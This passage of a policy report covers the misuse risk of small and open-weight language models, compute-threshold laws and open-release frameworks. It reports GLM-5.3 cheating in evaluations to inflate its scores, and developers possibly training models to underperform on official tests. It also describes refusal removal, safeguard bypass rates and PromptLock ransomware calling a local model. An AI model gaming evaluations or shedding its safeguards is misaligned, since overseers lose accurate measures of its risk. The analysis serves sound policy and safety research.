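The safety gap widens with size mainly because larger models contain more knowledge, and removing their refusals leaves that knowledge intact. In the Qwen family, the gap also widens because the larger original models refuse more often. The original Qwen2.5 1.5B complied with 75% of the dangerous biology requests, so removing its refusals could add little. A small safety gap can therefore mean that the original model had weak safeguards.

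Much of the gap's widening happens in models small enough to fit on a laptop. Llama's biology gap doubles between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and is no larger at 70 billion. The researchers could not use their best removal method on the smallest Qwen model or the largest Llama, and the method they used instead tends to make a model's answers worse. But when they used that weaker method on every Llama model, the 405-billion-parameter model had the widest gap.

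These scores probably overstate what small models can do. On the biology questions in *Deep Ignorance*, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, and Llama 3.2 1B scored only 57%. Recognising a correct answer is also much easier than guiding someone through weeks of laboratory work or writing an attack that runs. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate a model that is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

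### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger of the company's two gpt-oss models as dangerous as they could before the models' release in August 2025. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice puzzles in breaking into computer systems.

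The resulting model performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already rated below "High", the level at which its policy calls for strong safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, it might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release.

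The experiment was a demanding test, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods and equipment. But it used gpt-oss-120b, which needs about 68 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, while the 20-billion-parameter version needs about 11 GB and fits on an ordinary gaming card. The smaller model would probably also have stayed below High, but this is an inference from the larger model's results.

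Open-weight models have since become much more capable. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model released that February (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). A new model with the abilities of gpt-oss would add even less risk today, but only because more dangerous models are now available.

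### Malware that calls a local model

Within weeks of the 20-billion-parameter model's release, Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and his colleagues had used it to build ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment. They wanted to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack. The security company ESET found the program, named it PromptLock, and announced it on 26 August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Two days later ESET learned that it was a research prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Copies had reached VirusTotal, a website where people check suspicious files, but ESET had not seen PromptLock in a real attack, according to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025).

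Ordinary malware contains its harmful code, but the prototype contained only written instructions, which the model turned into code while the program ran (The Hacker News, 2025). Antivirus software often works by recognising known code, so code that can differ on each run is harder to catch. *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, published by Splunk, which sells security software, describes such attacks as more adaptive and harder to predict.

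Malware that relies on a hosted model has to contact the provider. A company can notice unexpected traffic to an AI service, and the provider can cancel the malware's API key. Defenders lose both opportunities if the model runs locally. But few office computers have a suitable model installed, and downloading an 11 GB file is conspicuous. Infosecurity Magazine notes that an attacker could keep the model on a separate server instead. The malware would then produce network traffic again, though to a less familiar address.

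Defenders can still watch what a program does. Ransomware has to read and alter large numbers of files, whoever wrote its code, and a model running on the victim's machine uses a lot of memory and processing power. The instructions stored inside the program are also a clue. The prototype shows that a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card can write the short scripts an attack needs when experts have planned the steps. It is much weaker evidence that such a model could break into a well-defended network on its own.

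### What GLM-5.3 can do

The largest open-weight models have gone much further. In September 2026, Anthropic's researchers tested how well Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to take control of it or steal data. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability.

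*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that, given known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6%, and the earlier GLM-5.2 in none. In a separate trial, a researcher spent less than an hour over one day directing GLM-5.3, which found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack.

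Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, and Vonk estimates that removing the safeguards entirely costs about $1,200. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers have reached similar conclusions about the model's ability, including CAISI, which called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular saw it succeed at multistage attacks. It broke the rules in other evaluations, however, which can inflate scores unless testers catch it.

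Epoch AI tested a more realistic attack. Browser developers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the code to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to compromise all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

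The $1,000 figure excludes most of the researchers' spending. Experiments and preparation brought the total for Firefox to over $100,000, although a criminal group could spread a similar cost over many attacks. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so an attacker would now need to find another.

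Similar attacks on Chrome by Epoch AI failed after about $100,000 of computing. But Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 in Anthropic's tests. A likely reason is that Anthropic's benchmark supplies a known flaw in one component, whereas Epoch AI was attacking the current browser with all its protections.

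Criminals have shown interest in these models. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). These discussions don't show how many attacks followed.

### When such ability might fit on one gaming card

GLM-5.3 is far too big for consumer hardware. It may have 744 billion parameters, like GLM-5, and even Flash, with 320 billion, would need about 180 GB of memory. A 32 GB gaming card can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or about 25 billion on long tasks.

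If the size needed for a given ability keeps halving every three and a half months, as in the *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, the wait is:

months = 3.5 × log₂(present size ÷ size that fits)

Getting from Flash to a 40-billion-parameter limit requires halving the size three times, which takes 10.5 months. The table counts from August 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The last column assumes that skill at building exploits reaches smaller models half as fast as general ability.

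| Starting size | Size that fits | Halving every 3.5 months | Halving every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 billion | 40 billion | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 320 billion | 25 billion | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 744 billion | 40 billion | November 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 744 billion | 25 billion | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

A reasonable central guess is that models running on consumer hardware will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in late 2027 or early 2028, but a date in early 2027 or after 2029 would not be very surprising. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that these models trail the leading ones by 6 to 12 months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so that lag would give an earlier date, between October 2026 and April 2027. That looks too early, given how far small models trail on the harder tests of late 2026.

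Specialised training could bring the date forward. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and another developer could train a small model the same way. Large open-weight models are also catching up at hacking. AISI measured their lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

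There are also reasons to expect a later date. The halving trend comes from general benchmarks, and small models do worse on long tasks such as building an exploit. Extreme compression is unlikely to bring that date forward, because at the rate PrismML achieved with Qwen3.6 27B, Flash would still take up about 46 GB, too much for one card.

Speed would matter too. At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, $1,000 buys about 330 million tokens. A gaming card writing 100 tokens per second would need more than five weeks to produce them. Much of the total would be text that the model reads, which is faster than writing. But Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so an attacker with one card could easily be too late to exploit a browser flaw. The attacker would have much more time to exploit a flaw in equipment that its owner seldom updates.

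### What novices achieve in a laboratory

Language models answer biology questions very well and help novices answer them too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on some of the tests.

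Practical work has produced a very different result. Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together simulate making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of participants with access to the models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

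Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with models nearly doubling the success rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports that the group with models did better on 16 of 17 measures, a sign of a small benefit, although the trend was not statistically significant.

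Manual skill probably explains the difference between the two kinds of study. A model can explain a procedure, but a beginner still has to handle tiny quantities without contaminating them, notice when something looks wrong and repeat steps that fail. Active Site's participants had a laboratory. Someone acting alone would also have to find equipment, obtain materials from suppliers that may check their customers, and avoid infecting themselves. A model on a laptop removes none of these obstacles, though it could advise on some of them without anyone noticing.

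The trial used the best hosted models of mid-2025. The small models of late 2026 may be roughly comparable on popular benchmarks, but they recall facts less reliably, so the trial is a fair guide to how much they would help a beginner now. It is a poorer guide to the leading models of 2026, which are much stronger, and to the models that will run on a laptop in two years. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists. They already have the manual skill, so advice on a difficult problem could help them more, and they can better spot a model's mistakes. Filtering the training data would also hinder them least.

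### Defenders use the same models

A model that can find a flaw in software can help the software's owner fix it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Open-weight models offer similar help to organisations that no AI company has selected. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The network equipment maker Cisco has released open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code.

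Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic replying in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points fit the Firefox results. The researchers used an open-weight model to find a serious flaw, which Mozilla fixed, but the fix protects only people who install it.

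Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, deliver them to users faster, and avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal. These measures work equally well whether the attacker uses a hosted model or a local one. They are hardest to apply to old routers, medical devices and factory equipment, which may go years without an update. Attackers will probably be able to use a small model against those devices well before they can use one against a current browser.

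## Why rules based on computing power miss small models

The main laws on advanced AI apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Most models that run on a laptop fall far below that threshold. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because a harmful campaign can need less computation than ordinary research.

### Why lawmakers count computation

Training computation is the number of additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations (FLOP), that computers perform to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this measure is appealing because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which the developer can estimate fairly easily. Developers also have to reserve processors in advance, so they know before training ends whether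 a model will cross a legal threshold. A developer that expects to cross the EU's threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission.

Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. The Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one at present.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) finds no strong technical basis for the exact thresholds. The Biden administration introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had crossed it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025.

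### The current lines

The EU sets two thresholds for the computing power used to train a model. Above 10^23 operations, the Commission generally treats a model that produces language as a general-purpose model, and its developer has duties such as documentation. Above 10^25, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. As of October 2026, three US states had enacted laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, which set the pattern, has a threshold of 10^26 operations.

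The last column of the table shows where a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would fall.

| Law or proposal | Line, in operations | Status in December 2026 | Example model's total compared with the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | In force | 7.2 times the line |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | In force | 7% |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | 0.7% |
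| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 0.7% |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Enacted | 0.7% |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Draft in the US House | 0.7% |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25 | Circulating in Congress | 7% |

California and New York also reserve their strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The figure for Anthropic's draft comes from a post by the investor David Sacks, which 24/7 Wall St. reproduces in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objects that a threshold of 10^25 would eventually cover much smaller companies.

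Other federal bills use additional criteria. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, varied developers' duties by size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the act's revised version with two newer bills, MONITOR and SAFE AI, mainly by how each would have models tested.

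### Working out a model's total

For most dense language models, the Commission's guidelines give this approximation:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training the example model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23, operations. This is about one-fourteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer would have to train the same model on about 208 trillion tokens to reach it.

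Some phone-sized models fall below even the lower EU threshold. One of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 floating-point operations.

Larger home models come closer to the upper threshold of 10^25 operations. A dense model with 40 billion parameters, about the most that fits on a 32 GB gaming card, would cross it after training on 42 trillion tokens. Developers have already trained much smaller models on 36 trillion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model needs far fewer operations, because training uses only the active parameters for each token. If a laptop model uses 3 billion parameters per token, training it on 36 trillion tokens takes about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

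The formula also gives the same result for some very different models. GLM-5 is far too big for a home computer but uses only 40 billion parameters per token, so its main training run would cross the EU's threshold at 42 trillion tokens, the same as the dense model that fits on a home computer. Later training and synthetic data would add to GLM-5's total compute.

### Distillation and synthetic data

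A distilled model can have abilities that took far more computation to create than its own training did. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as decoupling a model's abilities from the original training run.

Under the EU guidelines, a developer has to count the computation it spends generating synthetic training data, unless the data are public. This includes computation spent on data it throws away, so if it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the computation for all 100. But it doesn't have to count the computation used to train the teacher model.

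Counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data would rarely put a small model above the threshold. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, a third of what training on it takes. Suppose a teacher model that uses 40 billion parameters per token generates 10 trillion tokens for the example model, and the developer keeps one trillion of them for training. Generating them adds 8 × 10^23 operations and brings the total to about 1.5 × 10^24, less than a sixth of the EU's upper threshold.

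Lawyers have read the guidelines differently. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the computation used to train a model also counts toward its distilled and quantized versions. This reading fits a model quantized by its own developer, because the Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model. But it is hard to reconcile with the annex on distillation, which lets developers leave out the computation used to train the teacher, even when the teacher is an earlier form of the same model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

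New York's original RAISE Act was stricter because it also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the developer spent at least $5 million on the distillation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers removed this clause in March 2026 and adopted California's definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

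Even the original clause would probably have missed the example model. Based on the Commission's figures for a similar model, training the example model would take about 400,000 hours on H100 data-centre processors and cost about $1 million at an illustrative $2.50 an hour.

The states have no list as detailed as the Commission's, so it is less clear whether developers there must count the computation used to produce synthetic data. The answer hardly matters for a model whose training computation is less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold.

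### Changes by other people

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Quantization uses almost no computation. Fine-tuning the example model on 100 million tokens would use 1/150,000 of the original amount, and a user would need 5 trillion tokens to reach a third.

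The European Commission's guidelines say the underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But removing a model's refusals can make it much more dangerous while using very little computing power, so the guidelines' test based on computing power won't flag it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

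Rules based on computing power also don't count the computation people use when they run a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold laws and policies it compared imposes a duty based on this computation. A reasoning model on a laptop can therefore improve its answers by writing more intermediate steps without triggering a duty under those rules, using only more of the user's time and electricity.

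### RAND's simulated campaigns

Puri's estimates of the computing power that harmful campaigns need are based on past cases, so that their scale is realistic.

| Campaign | Past case | What the models generate | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A 2015 fraud that cost the network equipment maker Ubiquiti over $46 million | 2,500–25,000 emails | 15–30 days |
| Disinformation | About 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts | 15–30 days |
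| Fake sexual images | A 2019 app that made fake nude pictures | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |
| Voice cloning | Fraudulent phone calls | A spoken reply in a live conversation | 1–2 seconds |

Puri split each campaign into tasks, such as writing a post or turning text into speech. To measure the tasks, Puri ran small text, image and speech models on a V100, a data-centre processor that Nvidia introduced in 2017, with software that counts operations and memory traffic. The speed a campaign needs is then:

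speed needed = total operations for all tasks ÷ time allowed

Puri calculated the memory speed in the same way. Nobody knows the exact length of every message or the best model size, so Puri used Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats the calculation many times with random values drawn from a plausible range for each unknown. Model size, for example, ranged from 2 to 30 billion parameters. Puri took the middle 95% of results and widened that range tenfold at each end to allow for work the simulation left out and for more efficient software.

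A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could supply most of the estimated range of computing power needed for nearly every campaign. US export controls covered neither chip. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, exceeded the highest estimate for every campaign.

A laptop that runs an 8-billion-parameter model at 27 tokens per second could write the 65,000 posts in the Brexit disinformation case in about two days, while the original accounts took two weeks. This estimate assumes about 75 tokens per post, or 4.9 million tokens in total.

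Live voice cloning is more demanding because the reply has to arrive within seconds. At the top of Puri's range, a model with 30 billion parameters writes 30 tokens per second. At 16 bits per weight, the format Puri tested, the computer would have to read 1,800 GB per second, about twice what a V100 can read, but at 4.5 bits it would have to read only about 500 GB per second. Puri's estimates may therefore be too high for someone using a compressed model.

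### What the simulation assumes

Puri assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough, but admits that this is not fully proven. The assumption now looks sound for written text, but the evidence is weaker for a cloned voice that has to hold a live conversation.

The simulation also covers only the generation of text, sound and images. It assumes that the attacker in the phishing case already controls the company email accounts, though getting this control is often the hard part, and that the accounts in the Brexit case already exist.

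Puri's account of the Brexit network is weaker than the estimate of its size. The paper describes the network as "thought to have influenced" a major political event, but the study it cites is about automated accounts during a UK election, not the referendum. The paper also dates the campaign to 2017, a year after the vote. The number of posts is a reasonable basis for estimating computation, but not for concluding that a campaign of that size changes a result.

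### Lawful work needs as much computation

Puri then compared the campaigns with five ordinary, lawful uses of AI and concluded that each use needs more computation than any of the campaigns. If so, lowering a limit on computation would block all five uses before it blocked any campaign.

The table compares Puri's estimates for the lawful uses with a rough figure for the disinformation campaign, calculated at 2 operations per parameter for each token written.

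| Work | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10–100 |
| Screening a day's email for phishing at a firm of 1,000 people | 100–1,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of autonomous driving | 10,000–100,000 |
| **Disinformation campaign** | 10,000–600,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Training a system that recommends products or adverts | 1 million–10 million |

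The disinformation campaign clearly needs more computing power than two of the lawful uses, so Puri's claim is too strong. The email figure also seems to contain an error. Puri assumes that 1,000 employees each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens, which is 10 million tokens, but the paper gives 800,000. Correcting this raises the estimate to about 10,000 trillion operations, which matches the low end of the estimate for the campaign.

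A weaker conclusion still holds. The range of computation a botnet campaign needs to write its posts overlaps with the ranges for protein research and autonomous driving, so any limit on total computation that stopped the campaign would also block work in those fields, including a good deal of science.

Training thresholds have a different problem. They don't count this kind of work, and even the campaign's highest figure is about one seventeen-millionth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. A legislature could lower the training threshold enough to cover small models, as the EU's 10^23 threshold already does for many. But that would add paperwork for lawful developers without stopping a fraudster from using a copy of a model that is already public.

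### What chip export controls can do

Export controls restrict which countries can buy powerful chips. Puri notes that US officials have justified them partly by the risks of training and using AI "at scale". The controls can make large training runs slower and more expensive. They can also affect smaller runs. A run of 400,000 H100 hours takes about 1,000 of those processors 17 days, and a developer limited to weaker chips would need many more of them or much more time.

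Controls may also slow the improvement of small models if they leave a country's developers with fewer strong models to distil from. That effect is limited, because people anywhere can download small models that developers in other countries have released.

But the controls can do little to prevent the use of a small model that already exists. They covered none of the MacBook chips Puri examined, and these have become steadily faster. To stop people from running compressed models, a government would have to restrict ordinary laptops and gaming computers. Export rules also don't stop a criminal in a country where the chips are sold freely.

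### The defence of thresholds

A threshold can still be useful as a first filter. *Beyond Training* defends thresholds as a way to identify models that may be highly capable, but argues that they can't govern what happens after training. Filtering this way spares most small developers and university groups from expensive testing and directs it to the models most likely to have new dangerous abilities.

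Those models can also be an early sign of what smaller ones will do later. If models that run on consumer hardware match Mythos Preview's hacking ability in late 2027 or early 2028, software makers will have had more than a year and a half to prepare. Duties covering large open-weight models matter for compression too, because outsiders can quantize a model only if they have its weights.

Limits on computation are also useful where harm grows with scale, as in Puri's examples of drone swarms and mass surveillance. Watching millions of people continuously takes far more processing than writing a few thousand emails, so a government that can't get enough chips has to watch fewer people. These limits do much less to prevent a single targeted fraud.

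*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions for training thresholds to work. Training an advanced model must require a large cluster of processors that someone monitors, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. The first condition fails if developers learn to train large models across many small clusters. Small models threaten the second condition, which probably still holds for the most severe attacks but has already failed for phishing.

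The filter will also catch more models over time. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Many of these will no longer be among the most capable, and newer models below the threshold may match them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is fair if lawmakers never update a threshold or if they rely on it alone. The EU's law lets the Commission change the figure as algorithms and hardware improve, whereas SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

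### Testing capability instead

A regulator could instead test what a model can do, regardless of how much computing power its training used. EU law already allows some of this. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

That standard rises as the leading models improve, so a laptop model that matched Mythos Preview in 2028 could be as dangerous as Mythos Preview was in 2026 and still fall outside the category. A rule based on a fixed ability, such as building a working attack on an up-to-date browser, is more likely to cover a small model. The Center for Data Innovation wants CAISI to write a definition based on the abilities that matter for each risk, and to update it regularly. It also wants the category to stay small, which may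 be hard with a fixed standard because more ordinary models would meet it as they improve.

The three main federal bills would all create a testing system. Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations. Most of SAFE AI's measures would take 18 months to start. If the model size needed for a given ability kept halving every three and a half months, it would fall about 35-fold in that time.

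Good tests are expensive to design and quickly go out of date. Puri adds that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the official tests while keeping its dangerous abilities. There are also too many models for a regulator to give each one weeks of expert attention. Hugging Face's old leaderboard alone covered more than 5,000. A regulator could use cheap automated tests to pick a few for closer study, but would sometimes pick the wrong ones.

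People can also change a model after it has been tested. Quantizing a model seldom adds abilities, so a test of the original shows roughly the most a quantized copy can do, even if the copy refuses less. Fine-tuning, however, may add new ones. Testers can partly prepare for this by trying to make the model dangerous themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before its release. But that takes skill and money, and a result from 2026 may not hold once people have better training methods or data.

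Capability tests are most promising for hacking and biology, where models' abilities still differ widely. They would help much less with fraud, because many small models can already write a convincing phishing email. A test for that skill would flag a large share of the models people use for ordinary work.

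## Rules for release, hosting, labelling and use

Computing thresholds and capability tests depend on regulators finding the developer before it releases a model. Other rules apply later, to the websites that distribute models, the text people publish with them, or the people who use them to commit crimes. These rules depend less on the original developer, which matters once thousands of people have copies.

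### What restricting release would cost

Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, begins with the benefits of open release. Outsiders can check a developer's claims instead of trusting them. Small companies can build on a model they could not afford to train, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt one to their needs. Some safety research also needs the weights because it examines or changes what happens inside the model. Dombrowski and colleagues could measure the safety gap only because Meta and Alibaba had published their models.

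Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. If a few companies controlled every capable model, they could decide who may use one and at what price. This argument applies mainly to the largest open-weight models, since models that run on a laptop can't compete well with the best hosted ones. Small models are more valuable for privacy, low cost and offline use, so restricting them would hurt schools, clinics and individuals more than large companies.

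The same summary describes a public dispute between Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and wants the United States to develop more open models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours more caution. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the processors that people run open models on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

### The marginal-risk argument

Many defenders of open release would judge a model only by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what would exist without open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step method for assessing it. An analyst describes a threat, estimates the risk without open models, lists the existing defences, looks for evidence of marginal risk, assesses how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that the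 research available in 2024 was not good enough to estimate the marginal risk.

Blocking the release of one more small model that writes good phishing emails would prevent very little fraud, so the marginal-risk argument favours releasing it. The argument is much weaker for the first open-weight model that can build a working browser attack, because people could not already download a model with that ability.

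Critics answer that many small increases can add up to a large one. Regulators could account for this by comparing each model with its latest rivals and with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do at the start of 2025. Missing evidence is a harder problem. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, and nobody can count private misuse. A lack of documented harm is therefore weak evidence that a release was safe.

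### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is voluntary and concerns models close to the most advanced ones. It asks developers to consider four things before a release:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and what oversight exists there.
- **Threat source:** who might misuse it, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with as much money and skill as a developer.
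- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do after a well-resourced attacker has fine-tuned it, not just what it does as released.
- **Societal resilience:** how well people and institutions can prevent the harm or recover from it.

A release becomes unacceptable when the first three factors together create more risk than society can absorb. Developers then place the model in one of three zones.

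| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people alter the model | Publish the weights with documentation and basic safety measures |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, limit access to approved users, or offer a hosted version first |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

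The framework sets stricter limits for an open-weight model than for a hosted model with the same abilities, because the developer can't intervene after release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after it has spread, the framework offers no remedy except defences elsewhere in society.

One objection is that the framework recommends an overall judgement but gives no formula for combining the four considerations. A developer judging its own model has a reason to be lenient, which Tse and colleagues partly address by calling for outside audits of any open-weight model that surpasses the best closed ones. Resilience is also hard to use as a test because it varies between countries, and the weights can reach all of them. A release that well-defended banks can withstand may do more damage in countries where banks have weaker fraud controls.

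### Whether lighter duties suit small models

The framework requires its heaviest testing only for models that surpass the best closed models. Models that match the best closed models need standard tests, and those well below them need only simplified tests and industry self-governance. Nearly every model that runs on consumer hardware falls into this last group.

Lighter treatment of models that run on consumer hardware is mostly reasonable for now, because they are still far behind the leading models at hacking and give a novice little help in a laboratory. Months of testing these models would only confirm that they can write fraudulent messages.

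But "well below the frontier" shifts as the best models improve, as does the EU's test for systemic risk. A home model could match Mythos Preview's hacking ability and still need only simplified tests if the best hosted models were much stronger by then. The framework also sets fixed "red lines" for cyberattacks, biology and manipulation, but developers would know that such a model had crossed one only if the simplified tests measured those abilities well. Developers could avoid the problem by fully testing any model that brings a dangerous ability to consumer hardware for the first time, however far ahead the frontier is.

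Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests after material changes to a model and to check whether safeguards survive quantization, distillation and pruning, but hobbyists and other companies make many of the compressed copies. Tse and colleagues also say that those who adapt and host models need their own review processes. This is realistic for a company such as PrismML but not for an anonymous uploader. Once a skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and shared the result, ordinary users need only download it.

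### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's main example of a staged release. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions. It then widened access and offered a hosted version, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai gradually widened access to the same model, whereas OpenAI staged its 2019 release of GPT-2 mainly by publishing successively larger versions.

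Casper and colleagues explain that staged release lets a developer notice unexpected uses and change its safeguards or release plan while it still can. Security partners may also be able to fix some flaws before attackers get the model.

Releasing GLM-5.3 in stages did not make it hard to misuse. By September 2026, Anthropic's researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards in most of their simulated tests, and Epoch AI later used it to build attacks on Firefox. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Z.ai helped write the framework that presents the GLM-5.3 release as good practice, so neither company is neutral. But the Firefox results suggest that defenders still had much to fix after the staged release.

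Developers have good reason to keep the stages short, since a rival can publish an equally capable model while they wait. Short stages are still useful, because even a few weeks can be enough to repair a serious flaw in software that updates automatically. Staging has no effect on people who already hold a model's weights, and anyone can begin compressing the model on the day the last stage ends.

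### American, European and Chinese positions on open weights

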